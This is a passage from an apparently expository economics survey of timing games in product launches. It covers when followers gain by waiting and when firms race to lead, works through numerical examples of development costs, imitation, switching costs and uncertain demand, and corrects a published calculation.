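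In the first, consumers buy a fixed amount at any price up to 1. The cost of producing a unit starts at 1 and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the interest rate is also 10 per cent. The follower's best reply is to wait until its production cost is half the leader's, which takes 6.9 years. L peaks in year 6.9, but the curves cross earlier, in year 4.1, so the firms race.

In the second case, consumers buy more as the price falls, with sales equal to 1 minus the price. The peak and the crossing now coincide exactly. The result is a waiting game if production costs fall more slowly than the interest rate, and a race if they fall faster. If production costs fall by 5 per cent a year, for instance, the leader enters when its unit cost reaches one half and the follower enters when its own reaches one third. The follower then earns about 7 per cent more than the leader. The follower does better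 here than in the first case because its arrival lowers the price and brings in new buyers.

The result for process innovation depends on the rest of Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube's model and doesn't hold for every technology that cuts production costs.

### A follower that starts from nothing

All of these firms develop their products at the same time. When the leader launches, the follower already has a product of the same quality in its laboratory and only needs to improve it. Lambertini and Tedeschi, by contrast, assume that one firm has invented a product nobody else knows about, so only that firm can enter first. A second firm learns of the product at launch and then has to develop its own version from zero, at the same cost per unit of time. If the first firm launches at date q1, a rival product of quality q2 can't arrive before date q1 + q2.

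Under this assumption the follower can also launch a product worse than the leader's, which would have made no sense when both firms had reached the same quality. A weaker product takes less time and money to develop. The leader therefore has to predict whether its rival will launch a better product or settle for the cheaper end of the market.

Lambertini and Tedeschi find that the first entrant launches the better product when κ is below about 0.020. When κ is between about 0.020 and 0.06, the first entrant launches the weaker product and a better one follows. Between about 0.06 and 0.0625, they find no equilibrium in pure strategies, because the follower would want to undercut the leader's quality. They explain these results by arguing that a patient firm with low costs will take the time to develop a good product, while an impatient firm with high costs will not.

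These results appear to be the wrong way round. If κ = 0.01 and the discount rate and the strongest taste both equal 1, a leader aiming for the top of the market would launch at quality 1.08. Its rival would then overtake it with a product of quality 1.91, worth 0.033 to the rival on the day of the leader's launch, rather than develop a weaker product of quality 0.40, worth 0.0095.

Lambertini and Tedeschi get the opposite answer, apparently because of a calculation error. In their appendix, the leader's quality is 0.181 times that of a rival that overtakes it. Putting that ratio into their formula for the rival's best quality gives 1.08, which is the leader's quality, not the rival's. The ratio that fits is about 0.567.

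The leader's profits also support the opposite conclusion. At κ = 0.01, the leader earns 0.0735 by launching the weaker product and would earn 0.0706 from the better one, even if its rival agreed to stay below it in quality. At κ = 0.03, the corresponding profits are 0.0596 and 0.0628. The two strategies are equally profitable at a κ of about 0.020, as Lambertini and Tedeschi found, but below that point entering early with the weaker product is more profitable.

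In this recalculation, the leader still does better to enter early with a weaker product for κ up to about 0.036, because it would have to develop for too long before its rival stopped trying to overtake it. At κ = 0.03, for example, overtaking the leader stops being worthwhile only once its quality reaches about 1.41, and by then so much time has passed that the leader earns only 0.0557. When κ is above about 0.036, the leader develops for long enough that its rival settles for a weaker product.

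This order also makes more sense. If development is cheap, a rival will spend the time needed to overtake, so there is little point in trying to stay ahead. A leader with a good product is safer when development is expensive. These figures keep each product at its launch quality, but Lambertini and Tedeschi also let firms lower their quality later at no cost, which could change the follower's best reply.

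### Why the early, weak entrant earns more here

The correction doesn't affect Lambertini and Tedeschi's more interesting claim, that a firm can enter first with the weaker product and still earn more than its rival. At κ = 0.03, the leader launches at date 1.02 and the follower at date 2.81, which are years 10 and 28 if the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. The leader earns 0.0596 and the follower 0.0067, about a ninth as much, even though the follower's product is 75 per cent better.

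Dutta and colleagues found that the late, strong entrant earns at least as much. Lambertini and Tedeschi attribute the difference to the shape of the cost function, but that can't be the main reason, because the leader is far ahead even if development costs nothing. Two other assumptions separate the models. Lambertini and Tedeschi fix in advance which firm leads, so nobody can preempt it, and they make the follower start from zero. Changing these one at a time shows how much each contributes:

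| Assumptions | Leader and follower, c = 0 | Leader and follower, c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms develop side by side, either can lead | 0.0568 and 0.0568 | 0.0110 and 0.0194 |
| Firms develop side by side, roles fixed | 0.0590 and 0.0463 | 0.0110 and 0.0194 |
| Follower starts after the first launch, roles fixed | 0.0806 and 0.0126 | 0.0467, follower stays out |

When development is free, fixing the roles gives the leader a modest advantage, since it can wait for its best date without being preempted. At a development cost of 0.08, fixing the roles makes no difference, because nobody wanted to preempt the leader anyway. The follower's late start matters much more, because it gives the leader a long period alone on the market and delays the follower's revenue so much that discounting removes most of its value.

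The right-hand column also shows that the effect of high development costs depends on when the follower begins. A cost of 0.08 leaves the follower with the larger profit if the firms develop side by side, but keeps it out of the market if it has to start from nothing. In the second case, the leader can launch at date 0.68, as it would have done without any potential rival, and no product the follower could develop afterwards would repay its cost.

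Expensive development therefore produces a second-mover advantage only if the follower has already done much of its own work when the leader launches, or can catch up cheaply. Lambertini and Tedeschi defend their assumption by citing studies from the 1980s that found imitation can be very costly. Many real followers presumably fall between the two models, with some of their own work done and something to learn from the leader's product.

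Lambertini and Tedeschi later published a simpler, two-period version, *Would you like to enter first with a low-quality good?* (2007). In its only equilibrium, the first entrant again sells the weaker product and earns more. They also prove that this order of entry is socially efficient, so in this model a regulator who cared about both consumers and firms would have no reason to make the first firm wait.

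## Which firm gets to wait

In a waiting game, one of the firms still has to launch first. In the earlier example with a κ of 0.08, scaled to tastes up to 7, a thousand consumers per unit of taste and a discount rate of 10 per cent, development costs each firm 39,200 a year. One firm should launch in year 3.8 and earn about 54,000 over its lifetime, and the other should follow in year 9.8 and earn about 95,000. Leading and following become equally profitable only if nobody launches until year 5.0, when each is worth about 50,000.

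If the firms are identical, either could take either of these roles, and the model gives them no basis for expecting one assignment over the other. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, describe the choice of roles as an additional strategic problem that the firms have to solve before the timing game starts. They add that firms may avoid this problem by randomizing.

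### A war of attrition

A firm plays a mixed strategy when it leaves its launch date to chance, at odds it has chosen. In the equilibrium where identical firms behave identically, neither launches before year 3.8. After that, each launches with a small probability in every short interval. As *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) describes the standard logic, the cost of another instant of delay has to balance the chance that the rival gives in. Each firm's launch rate is therefore

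−L′(t)/(F(t) − L(t)),

where −L′(t) is how fast the leader's profit is falling and F(t) − L(t) is what a firm gains if its rival launches first. Economists call this a war of attrition.

In the example, the war usually lasts almost as long as it can. There is roughly a 70 per cent chance that neither firm has launched by year 4.8, and half the time the first launch comes after year 4.9. The firms hold out because delaying the first launch from year 3.8 to year 5.0 lowers the eventual leader's profit by only about 6 per cent, though it lowers the follower's by almost half.

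Each firm can expect to earn 54,000 from this war, the same as it would earn by leading in year 3.8, so the follower's extra 41,000 disappears. In *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023) model uncertain demand and also find that a firm's value in the mixed equilibrium equals the leader's value when the roles are settled.

The mixed equilibrium is a poor guide to what unequal firms would do. Each firm's launch rate has to keep its rival indifferent between launching and waiting, so it depends on the rival's costs, not its own. If one firm's losses from waiting double, its rival's launch rate doubles, and the firm with the larger losses is more likely to be the follower. It seems more plausible that this firm would launch first.

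### An incumbent that would rather wait

Differences between firms can also determine which one enters early and which one waits, without any randomizing. Dutta and colleagues first suppose that the incumbent already earns a profit in the market and loses it as soon as either firm launches the new product. The other firm is a newcomer with no existing profit to lose. Economists have long expected incumbents to innovate late, because a new product destroys the profits from the old one.

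The existing profit raises L and F by the same amount at each date, so the curves still cross in year 5.0. But it makes the incumbent's best launch date later, because each month of delay earns another month of the old profit. With an existing profit of 5,000 a year, the incumbent would launch in year 4.5 if it had to lead, while the newcomer's best date is still year 3.8.

The newcomer can use this difference. Suppose both firms expect it to launch in year 3.8 and earn 54,000, but it doesn't launch. The argument then runs as follows:

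1. The incumbent asks why the newcomer gave up a sure 54,000.
2. If the newcomer still meant to lead, waiting would only have reduced its profit.
3. If it expects the incumbent to launch in year 4.5, waiting makes sense, because following would then bring it 68,000.
4. The incumbent concludes that the newcomer intends to follow, and launches in year 4.5.
5. The newcomer foresees all this and lets year 3.8 pass.

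This is forward induction, in which a player reads a rival's past move as evidence of what the rival plans to do next. Dutta and colleagues use a formal version by the game theorist Eric van Damme. It rejects an equilibrium if a player can deviate to a point where exactly one way of continuing would leave that player better off and every other way would leave it worse off. In the only equilibrium that survives here, the incumbent leads.

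The incumbent can't send the same signal. When the newcomer's best date arrives, the incumbent's is still months away, so it would be waiting whether it planned to go first or second.

The incumbent earns about 70,000 in this outcome, including its old profits, and would have earned about 110,000 by following. With a large enough existing profit, the incumbent's best launch date is so late that the newcomer earns more by leading in year 3.8 than by following. In the example, the newcomer leads once the existing profit exceeds about 7,700 a year, a sixth of what the leader's new product would bring in while alone on the market. An incumbent with an existing profit of 10,000 a year therefore follows and earns about 126,000. Doubling the existing profit from 5,000 to 10,000 a year adds far more to the incumbent's lifetime total than the old product itself brings in, because it changes who leads.

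If the identical firms would have raced, they still race when one of them has existing profits. Those profits raise both curves together, so the crossing still comes first.

### How much forward induction asks of the firms

The incumbent has to know the newcomer's best date and treat the missed launch as deliberate. But products are often late for other reasons, and in the example a newcomer that launched in year 4.5 instead of 3.8 would lose only 2 per cent of its profit. The incumbent would find it hard to tell such a small mistake from a signal. The newcomer also has to trust the incumbent to draw the right conclusion. If the incumbent keeps waiting, the newcomer gains nothing and may have to launch after all.

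The argument is even more fragile when the firms are nearly alike. Dutta and colleagues point out that some asymmetries select an outcome "no matter how small" they are. For instance, an existing profit of 100 a year is enough, but it makes the incumbent's best date less than two weeks later than the newcomer's. The newcomer would have to communicate its whole plan by staying quiet for that time.

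### A firm that earns more from the new product

Dutta and colleagues also consider a firm that has no existing profit in the market but would earn more than its rival from the new product, perhaps because it sells similar ones. This firm enters first if its proportional advantage is larger when it is alone in the market than when both firms are in it. If the proportional advantage is the same in both phases, the curves still cross on the same date for both firms, and either could enter first. If it is larger when both are in the market, the other firm enters first.

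Suppose the stronger firm would earn 10 per cent more than its rival would when alone in the market, and the same as its rival once both have launched. Leading becomes more profitable than following in year 4.5 for the stronger firm, but still only in year 5.0 for its rival. The stronger firm will therefore launch no later than year 4.5. Its rival knows this and would rather follow then than lead earlier. Because the rival will wait, the stronger firm launches at its own best date, year 4.2. It earns 69,000 and the weaker firm earns 78,000.

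The stronger firm therefore earns less because everyone knows it will give in first. If its advantage while alone in the market were 20 per cent, it would still enter first, in year 4.6, but it would earn more than the follower, about 84,000 against 62,000.

This argument assumes much less about the firms than forward induction does. Each firm only has to expect the other to act in its own interest from now on, without interpreting a missed launch. Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra (2025), in *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, reach a similar result for politicians. Two candidates would each like to see the other's platform before announcing their own, and the stronger candidate commits first.

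### Racing even though following always pays more

In these examples, the leader launches on the date that suits it best. But Smirnov and Wait found in *Preemption with a second-mover advantage* that unequal firms can race to launch first even when both would always rather follow.

A small example shows how. Suppose firms A and B can launch in any of four years. Odd years suit A's product and even years suit B's, perhaps because of the components each needs. If neither has launched by the end of year 4, both earn nothing. The profits are:

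| Year of first launch | A, if A leads | A, if B leads | B, if B leads | B, if A leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

In every row, each firm earns more by following than by leading. But if the game reaches year 4, A would lose money by launching, so B launches and A gets 5. A can get 6 by launching in year 3, which would leave B with 4. B can get 5 by launching in year 2, which would leave A with 3. A therefore launches in year 1, earning 4 and leaving B with 2. Both firms would have earned more by waiting until year 4, when A would have got 5 and B 8.

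The same unravelling occurs in the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop. The total payoff grows while they continue, but a first player who reasons backwards from the end stops immediately. Smirnov and Wait find that immediate entry is possible in a continuous version of the game, and connect their results to premature product launches. In the table, A launches in year 1 only if it expects B to follow the same chain of reasoning through every later year.

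The race also occurs only if the follower's profit sometimes rises as the leader delays. In the table, A's profit from following goes from 5 to 3 and back up to 7. If it never rose, a firm that planned to launch before its own best date could wait for that date instead. If the rival launched in the meantime, the firm would follow and earn more than it could have by leading at its best date. Otherwise, it would lead at that date. It would gain by waiting in either case, so nobody would rush. In the earlier sections' models of improving products, the follower's profit falls throughout, which makes this kind of race unlikely there.

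Firms can also launch too early if leading earns more than following at some dates. Smirnov and Wait (2018), in *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players*, call this blocking entry. Suppose A can earn 6 by launching with an old technology in year 2 or 10 with a new one in year 9. B would earn only 3 by following A in year 9, so it would rather lead in year 6 and earn 4, which would leave A with 5. A can't trust B to wait until year 9, so it launches in year 2 with the old technology.

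Blocking also makes the effects of policy harder to predict. Smirnov and Wait show that when firms are identical, raising the leader's profit, for instance with a subsidy, either brings the first launch forward or leaves its date unchanged. When firms are unequal, changing the leader's or the follower's profits can make the first launch earlier or later.

### More than two firms

A firm that waits may be one of several, all hoping to launch next. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, study races among identical firms where delay makes entry cheaper. Two firms always launch at different times, but with three or more, some may launch at the same moment.

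Suppose entry costs 100 million today and the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, with interest also at 10 per cent. Firms earn nothing before they enter. A sole firm then earns 8 million a year, each of two firms earns 6 million, and each of three earns 3 million. The last firm enters in year 19. The other two compete to avoid being last, which brings the second entry forward to year 8. A firm would have to enter even earlier, and pay more, to have the market to itself. The extra 2 million a year isn't worth that, so two firms enter together in year 8. If a sole firm earned 9.5 million instead, one firm would enter in year 6.9 and the next in year 8.

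With these costs, the first two firms enter together whenever a drop from two firms to one would raise a firm's profit by no more than a drop from three to two. Launches can therefore cluster because firms are racing to be second, so clustering doesn't prove that they are copying or learning from one another.

Clustering may disappear when the firms differ. Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2023), in *Sunk costs, entry and clustering*, study three firms with different entry costs and find that no firms enter together if the two lowest costs differ at all. The firm with the middle cost may enter first when the three costs are similar, but the firms enter in order of cost, lowest first, when the costs are far apart.

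The more general model in *General timing games with multiple players*, by Matros and colleagues, nevertheless offers a new explanation for clusters of unequal firms. Rossetto (2024), in *To preempt or not to preempt?*, lets the market develop unpredictably and finds that clusters tend to get larger as the market fills up. But if firms compete after entry by choosing quantities and demand is linear, they always enter one at a time.

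### When the better role keeps changing

So far the firms have known from the start how L and F will change over time. In an unpredictable market, the same firms may want to follow in one year and race to lead in another. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, finds that firms may launch gradually when following pays more, as in a war of attrition, whereas a race to lead typically ends in a sudden launch.

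*Quick or Persistent?* (Steg and Thijssen, 2018) models both situations together. Two firms share a market that earns them nothing, and either can pay to move to a new one. If one moves, each firm has a monopoly. The value of each market changes randomly. If the new market is much better, both firms rush to move. If it is worth entering but a monopoly in the old market would be worth more, each firm hopes its rival will move. If the new market is poor, both stay.

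When values change predictably, a war of attrition in this model always ends with one of the firms moving. When they change at random, it can end without a move, either because the new market loses its appeal or because the old one declines and the firms start to race. The second possibility makes waiting risky, because both markets may get worse, the old one by more, and the firms then race to enter a new market that is worth less than before. So a firm may move while following still pays more than leading, and earlier than it would if nobody could preempt it.

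In Dai and colleagues' model, the follower's advantage is a lower entry cost, since it can learn from the leader's mistakes. The leader has the market to itself until the follower enters, and then they share it equally. If the follower's cost saving is moderate, behaviour can change four times as demand rises:

- At low demand, both firms wait because entry doesn't yet pay.
- At somewhat higher demand, they race.
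- Above that, each enters at random, and the leader has some time alone.
- Then both wait again, because a leader would have too little time alone and half the market is not yet attractive enough.
- At very high demand, each enters at random and the other follows immediately.

More demand can therefore make entry less likely. To see how long the firms might wait at very high demand, suppose the leader pays 100 million to enter, the follower pays 40 million, and the market is worth 40 million a year. Waiting a year costs a firm its 20 million share of the market but saves 10 million in interest, for a net cost of 10 million. If its rival enters first, the firm saves 60 million. Waiting and entering are therefore equally attractive when the rival enters at a rate of one sixth per year. If both firms enter at this rate and demand stays the same, the first entry takes three years on average.

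Dai and colleagues find that such delays waste much of the opportunity's value, and far more of it when firms randomize than when their roles are settled. Firms therefore share an interest in settling who leads, even though they disagree about who should.

### How a firm can secure the waiting role

A firm is best placed to wait when its rival has more to gain from entering early. In the earlier example, an extra 10 per cent while alone in the market was enough to make the stronger firm enter first. A patient firm should therefore prefer a rival that does unusually well without competition to one that does well against competitors.

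Losing less money while waiting also helps a firm, but only if the difference is large enough that its rival can't afford to hold out. Steg and Thijssen report a similar rule for firms deciding whether to leave a shrinking market. The firm that could survive longer as a monopolist wins, and its rival leaves as soon as staying starts to cost it money.

A firm without either advantage can try to commit itself to waiting. In the example with identical firms, one could sign a contract to pay a penalty if it launches before year 5.0. A penalty of about 3,300 would be enough, because launching at the best possible moment earns only about that much more than waiting until year 5.0. The rival would then know that holding out was pointless and would launch in year 3.8, giving the committed firm the 95,000. An AI developer's public promise to delay a release could work the same way if breaking it harmed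 the developer enough.

The rival has to learn of the commitment before year 3.8 and before making its own. If both firms commit without knowing that the other has, they will race in year 5.0 and earn about 50,000 each, less than either would have earned by leading in year 3.8.

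## What upgrades, switching costs and imitation change

If a product's quality doesn't change after launch, the follower has a fixed standard to beat. Dutta and colleagues extend their model to let a product keep improving after launch, provided that it improves more slowly in the market than in the laboratory.

### Improvement after launch

Suppose quality rises by 1 a year in the laboratory and by s a year in the market. Both firms have equally good products on the day the leader launches. The follower's product then gains 1 − s a year on the leader's until the follower launches too. A follower that waits θ years therefore opens a quality gap of (1 − s)θ, which stays constant because both products then improve at the same speed.

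In Dutta and colleagues' example, the follower's revenue is proportional to the quality gap, so at a discount rate of 10 per cent its best wait is ten years whatever the value of s, the speed of improvement in the market as a fraction of laboratory speed. The gap is 10 if products don't improve in the market, 5 if they improve at half the laboratory speed, and 2 if they improve at four fifths. The follower's revenue shrinks in the same proportion, while the leader has a better product to sell during its years alone in the market. The follower's advantage was never more than 3.5 per cent, and an s of about one thirtieth removes it.

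The follower has more to lose in the example with development costs of 39,200 a year, where the leader earned 54,000 and the follower 95,000. The table below adds free improvement in the market to that example. The leader's product improves only until the follower arrives, and then both products stay as they are, which keeps the calculation short.

| Speed in the market, as a share of laboratory speed | First launch | Second launch | Quality gap at second launch | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
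|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 3.8 (waiting) | year 9.8 | 6.0 | 54,000 | 95,000 |
| 10 per cent | year 3.3 (waiting) | year 9.3 | 5.4 | 66,000 | 89,000 |
| 20 per cent | year 2.7 (waiting) | year 8.6 | 4.7 | 77,000 | 83,000 |
| 25 per cent | year 2.4 (race) | year 8.2 | 4.3 | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| 50 per cent | year 0 (race) | year 5.1 | 2.6 | 88,000 | 88,000 |

The follower's advantage shrinks steadily as products improve faster after launch, and it disappears when they improve at a little under a quarter of the laboratory speed. In each of the first four rows, the leader's product has reached a quality of 3.8 or 3.9 by the time the follower arrives. As that speed rises, the leader does more of the work after launch, when it earns revenue and no longer pays for development. At half the laboratory speed, both firms try to launch on the first day with a product that is worth almost nothing.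 If the leader had to pay for improvements after launch, it would gain less from them, so the follower's advantage would survive at somewhat higher speeds.

### When both firms can keep innovating

Even in models where products improve gradually, each firm launches only once. Dutta and colleagues wrote in 1993 that economists were far from understanding repeated innovation well when firms can also wait and improve their products. Models of repeated innovation at the time assumed that each invention arrived finished, so firms adopted it immediately.

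Baron (2020), in *Vertical differentiation, product innovation, and dynamic competition*, lets two firms innovate for as long as they like. In each period, either firm can spend money on an innovation that may or may not succeed. He finds three kinds of equilibrium:

- In a running–coasting equilibrium, one firm keeps innovating and the other spends nothing.
- In a leapfrog equilibrium, the firm with the weaker product innovates in order to overtake.
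- In the third kind, both firms innovate. If both succeed, the gap between them stays the same and each has paid for nothing.

A coasting firm benefits from its rival's innovation because a wider quality gap softens price competition, and Baron finds that the coasting firm can earn more than the innovator. The standard model from the first section shows when this could happen. Suppose two firms both sell products of quality 1, so that neither earns anything, and either can pay to raise its quality to 2. If one does, it earns 16,000 a period and the other earns 2,000. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, these revenues are worth 160,000 and 20,000 today. If the innovation costs between 140,000 and 160,000, it is still worth making, but the coasting firm ends up with the larger profit.

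That range is narrow, and it exists only because the firms start out level. In this example, a firm that is ahead can stop spending and still collect 16,000 a period for as long as its rival coasts. The rival can never collect more than about 3,100, however good the other product becomes. Baron also attributes the coasting firm's success to a larger market share, but the standard model rules that out when production is free.

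In a running–coasting equilibrium, the firm with the weaker product has the advantage. A firm that waits to build a better product may end up paying for both firms' improvements, so launch order no longer determines which firm earns more.

In the leapfrog equilibrium, a better product earns more, but only for a time. In Baron's model, the trailing firm never innovates just to narrow the gap, because that would intensify price competition. If the qualities are 1 and 2, a trailing firm that jumps to 3 raises its revenue from 2,000 to about 17,600 a period, while its rival's revenue falls from 16,000 to about 2,900. The rival then has the same reason to jump. In the first section's example with launches at dates 1 and 2, the follower needed seven eighths of a period to make up for the leader's head start, ignoring discounting. If the leader can overtake the follower's product sooner than that,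 the follower never catches up in profit.

Baron's motivating example is the rivalry between Intel and AMD in PC processors. Intel held over two thirds of the market and usually had the faster chips. AMD spent more than twice as large a share of its sales on innovation as Intel did, but Intel spent over four times as much in total. AMD's profit stayed flat for most of the period. Baron asks whether AMD was in a racing equilibrium or whether its chief executive was simply determined to race. In the second case, both companies might have made more profit if AMD had coasted at the cheaper end of the market.

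### Work that a firm holds back

A firm that can release many versions also has to decide when to release each one. Borkovsky (2017), in *The timing of version releases*, separates this decision from the decision to do the research. Each of two firms accumulates unreleased improvements and pays a cost whenever it puts them into a new version, at which point some of them may fail. The model has no analytical solution, so Borkovsky computes its equilibria numerically.

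The outcome depends on how much buyers' tastes differ in ways unrelated to quality. If they differ little, a better version wins most of the market, so the firms race, investing heavily and releasing often until one of them dominates. A stock of unreleased work can decide such a race before anyone launches. In one case, two firms sell equally good products, but one has six improvements in reserve and the other has two. The firm with six improvements has a 43 per cent chance of releasing a new version each period, while the other has largely given up and has a 4 per cent chance.

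When buyers' tastes differ moderately, the leader at times holds back improvements while the follower sharply cuts its research. If the follower invested more, the leader would release its improvements. The follower seldom recovers. If the two firms' products on sale are equally good, but the follower has one unreleased improvement and the leader has three, the follower has less than a 2 per cent chance of having the better product 100 periods later.

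If customers' tastes differ a lot, a large lead by one firm sets off expensive competition in research, so both firms avoid opening a large lead and neither comes to dominate.

These results suggest that delay hurts a firm less than the one-launch models imply, because unreleased work can discourage a rival, but only if it is further along than the rival's. A firm that releases late because it has finished less work is in the weak position, and waiting longer doesn't help it.

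Borkovsky also finds that raising the cost of a release can make releases more frequent. A higher cost makes it harder for a trailing firm to catch up, which makes the lead more secure and gives firms more reason to compete for it. An extra cost, such as a compulsory test, could therefore in principle make releases more frequent. But the model fixes the total number of buyers, so a firm can gain sales only by taking them from its rival. A firm that could also attract new customers would have other reasons to release.

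### Customers who would rather stay

In all of these models, buyers switch to a better product as soon as its price makes it the better deal. Smirnov and Wait's paper on generalized timing games includes an example in which buyers need a larger advantage before they switch. Quality in the example equals the square of the launch date, so it improves faster and faster, and development is free. Once the first firm has been the only seller for a time τ, its customers switch only if the second product gives them an extra benefit of at least τ²/2.

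If the leader launches at date 1 with quality 1 and the follower at date 2 with quality 4, the switching cost is 0.5. The buyer who values quality most would pay 3 for the difference in quality, so the switching cost is a sixth of that. After the follower launches, the switching cost raises the leader's revenue by 36 per cent and lowers the follower's by 27 per cent.

The switching cost also changes the shape of F, which fell throughout in the earlier models of improving products. Now it rises at first, because a very early leader's customers have had longer to settle in. The following values come from Smirnov and Wait's formulas, with a discount rate of 1 and a market that lasts indefinitely:

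| Leader's launch date | Follower's profit, no switching cost | Follower's profit, with switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.068 |

L also rises and then falls, and the two curves cross once. In the only equilibrium, the firms race to the crossing and earn the same amount.

The firms would race even without switching costs, because development is free. The switching cost brings the first launch forward from date 1.62 to date 1.39, which makes the first product about a quarter worse, and each firm earns 13 per cent less. Captive customers are valuable, so the firms launch sooner to win them and compete that value away.

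The firms also race in Smirnov and Wait's companion example, where waiting makes a product cheaper to produce. The longer the first firm has the market to itself, the larger the share it keeps after its rival arrives. It keeps half the market if the rival follows at once and about 70 per cent if the rival enters one unit of time later.

Switching costs can eliminate the second-mover advantage in the example where development costs 39,200 a year. If the switching cost grows in proportion to the leader's time alone in the market, as the quality gap does, the advantage disappears once the switching cost reaches about a tenth of what the keenest buyer would pay for the better quality. The follower loses some customers and has to charge the rest less. It has also spent twice as much as the leader on development, so a moderate fall in revenue removes most of its profit.

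### Quality when demand is uncertain

In the models so far, both firms knew how large the market would be. Pawlina and Kort, in *Strategic Quality Choice under Uncertainty*, let the number of customers rise and fall at random. One firm has the right to enter first. Each firm chooses when to enter and at what quality, and pays a one-off cost that rises steeply with quality.

The follower generally launches the better product because it enters when the market is larger, so each improvement reaches more customers and earns back more of its cost. This advantage doesn't depend on having more time for research. The quality gap grows with uncertainty. In one set of calculations, when the yearly volatility of customer numbers is 5 per cent, the leader's quality is 0.97 and the follower's is 1.16. At 15 per cent, the figures are 1.42 and 2.02, and at 25 per cent they are 3.45 and 9.17.

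Here, the leader generally earns more than the follower while both firms stay in the market, despite its weaker product, because it has had years of revenue before the follower arrives. That changes if the follower drives the leader out. If the leader's quality is low enough, the follower does this just by choosing the quality it would want as a monopolist. If the leader's quality is somewhat higher, the follower deliberately chooses a quality just good enough to make staying unprofitable for the leader. A leader that expects this can raise its own quality, which delays the follower's entry but doesn't prevent it.

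Pawlina and Kort find that a leader is less safe if it can upgrade when its rival arrives. When neither firm can change its quality and the firms compete by choosing quantities, both stay in the market in eight of the nine cases calculated. When the leader can make one upgrade, it leaves in eight of the nine. The follower chooses its quality knowing that the leader will reconsider, and picks a level at which the leader's best reply is to quit. A leader that can't change its product is harder to push out because it has already spent its money.

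This result comes partly from the generous assumption that a leader with adjustable quality gets back everything it invested in quality if it leaves the market. That makes leaving much easier than it would be for most firms.

*The Strategic Value of Flexible Quality Choice* (Pawlina and Kort, 2002), an earlier paper by the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, better quality raises running costs instead of the initial investment, and a flexible leader can adjust quality continually. That leader can keep a follower out while offering no more than a monopolist's quality, because potential rivals know it could raise quality as soon as one entered. If the leader's quality is fixed, the follower is worth more than the leader. The ability to upgrade can therefore protect or ruin the first entrant, depending on whether it can keep responding and how much it recovers by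 leaving the market.

### Learning whether the technology pays

When nobody knows whether a new technology will make money, a follower may also gain by waiting to see how the first adopter does. Heidrun Hoppe modelled this in 2000. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) groups her model with others in which information from the first mover can produce either a race or a waiting game, depending on how much of it reaches the rival.

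A small example shows what the information is worth. Adoption costs 100 million. If the technology works, each firm earns 240 million from it over its lifetime, and the leader earns an extra 30 million during its year as the only adopter. If the technology fails, it earns nothing. The follower waits a year, sees the result and adopts only if the technology works. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

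If the chance of success is 50 per cent, the leader can expect 35 million and the follower about 64 million. The follower gives up the year alone in the market and earns its money later, but half the time it avoids wasting 100 million. If the chance is 90 per cent, the leader can expect 143 million and the follower about 115 million. Leading pays more once the chance of success exceeds about 70 per cent. The follower therefore has the advantage in a technology's early years, when success is doubtful, but that advantage fades once firms are confident that the technology works.

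*Learning and the Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Jaske, 2022) makes the speed of learning depend on the leader's sales, so the follower may learn slowly if the leader sells little. The two firms in the model are unequal, and although either may lead in some cases, often only one of them can.

### Copying the leader's product

A follower that has learned about demand still has to develop a product, but imitation can save it that work too. In 1987, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied a game between unequal firms in which the first to invent can license its invention and the other can imitate it. As in the other models of that period, the invention is complete from the start, so the follower can't offer anything better.

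Billette de Villemeur and colleagues show that the cost of copying determines whether firms race to enter a market or wait for each other. In their model, two identical firms can enter a growing market whose size is uncertain. The first pays the cost of innovation, the second pays the cost of imitation, and then both earn the same amount. If copying is cheap, each firm waits for the other. If it is expensive, they race. At a critical cost in between, leading and following are equally profitable, and the firms' combined expected profit is highest because neither wastes money by rushing or holding out.

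Suppose there is no uncertainty, innovation costs 100 million, interest is 10 per cent, and a firm alone in the market earns three times as much as each of two competitors. The critical cost of imitation is then about 46 million if the market grows by 2 per cent a year, 56 million if it grows by 5 per cent, and 62 million if it grows by 8 per cent. In a fast-growing market, the first firm is alone while the market is still small, so those years are worth less relative to later years. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that volatile demand, like fast growth, makes a waiting game more likely.

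Very cheap copying can delay a product for decades. In the example with 5 per cent growth, if imitation costs 40 million, a leader that entered early would lose money, so it waits until each of two firms would earn 10 million a year. Its rival then copies it immediately. A licence increases both firms' lifetime profits. If the follower pays the 40 million to the leader instead of spending it on imitation, the leader enters ten years sooner, when each firm would earn 6 million a year. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues find that, in their own model, a licensing agreement always increases efficiency, while a takeover can raise or lower welfare.

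Imitation costs more when a product is patented or hard to take apart and study. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues conclude that regulators should never let this cost fall below a certain minimum. They favour protection strong enough to cause a race when growth and volatility are low and firms have more incentive to imitate than is good for society.

A follower can earn more than the leader by copying or by doing better work, but the two routes reward different behaviour. One test is whether the follower would still earn more if it had to pay for all of its own development. In the imitation example it would not. If innovation and imitation both cost 100 million, a firm that was sure of leading would earn five times as much as its follower. In the development-cost example, the follower already pays in full and still earns more because its product is better.

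Many followers copy what is on sale and then improve it. Suppose the follower in the development-cost example did no work until the leader launched in year 3.8, copied the leader's product that day at no cost, and then developed it further at the usual cost. It would still launch the same product as before in year 9.8, but it would save 124,000 and so earn 219,000 instead of 95,000. That is 165,000 more than the leader would earn. Three quarters of the difference would come from copying, and only 41,000 from having the better product.

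## Evidence from markets on early weak and late strong entrants

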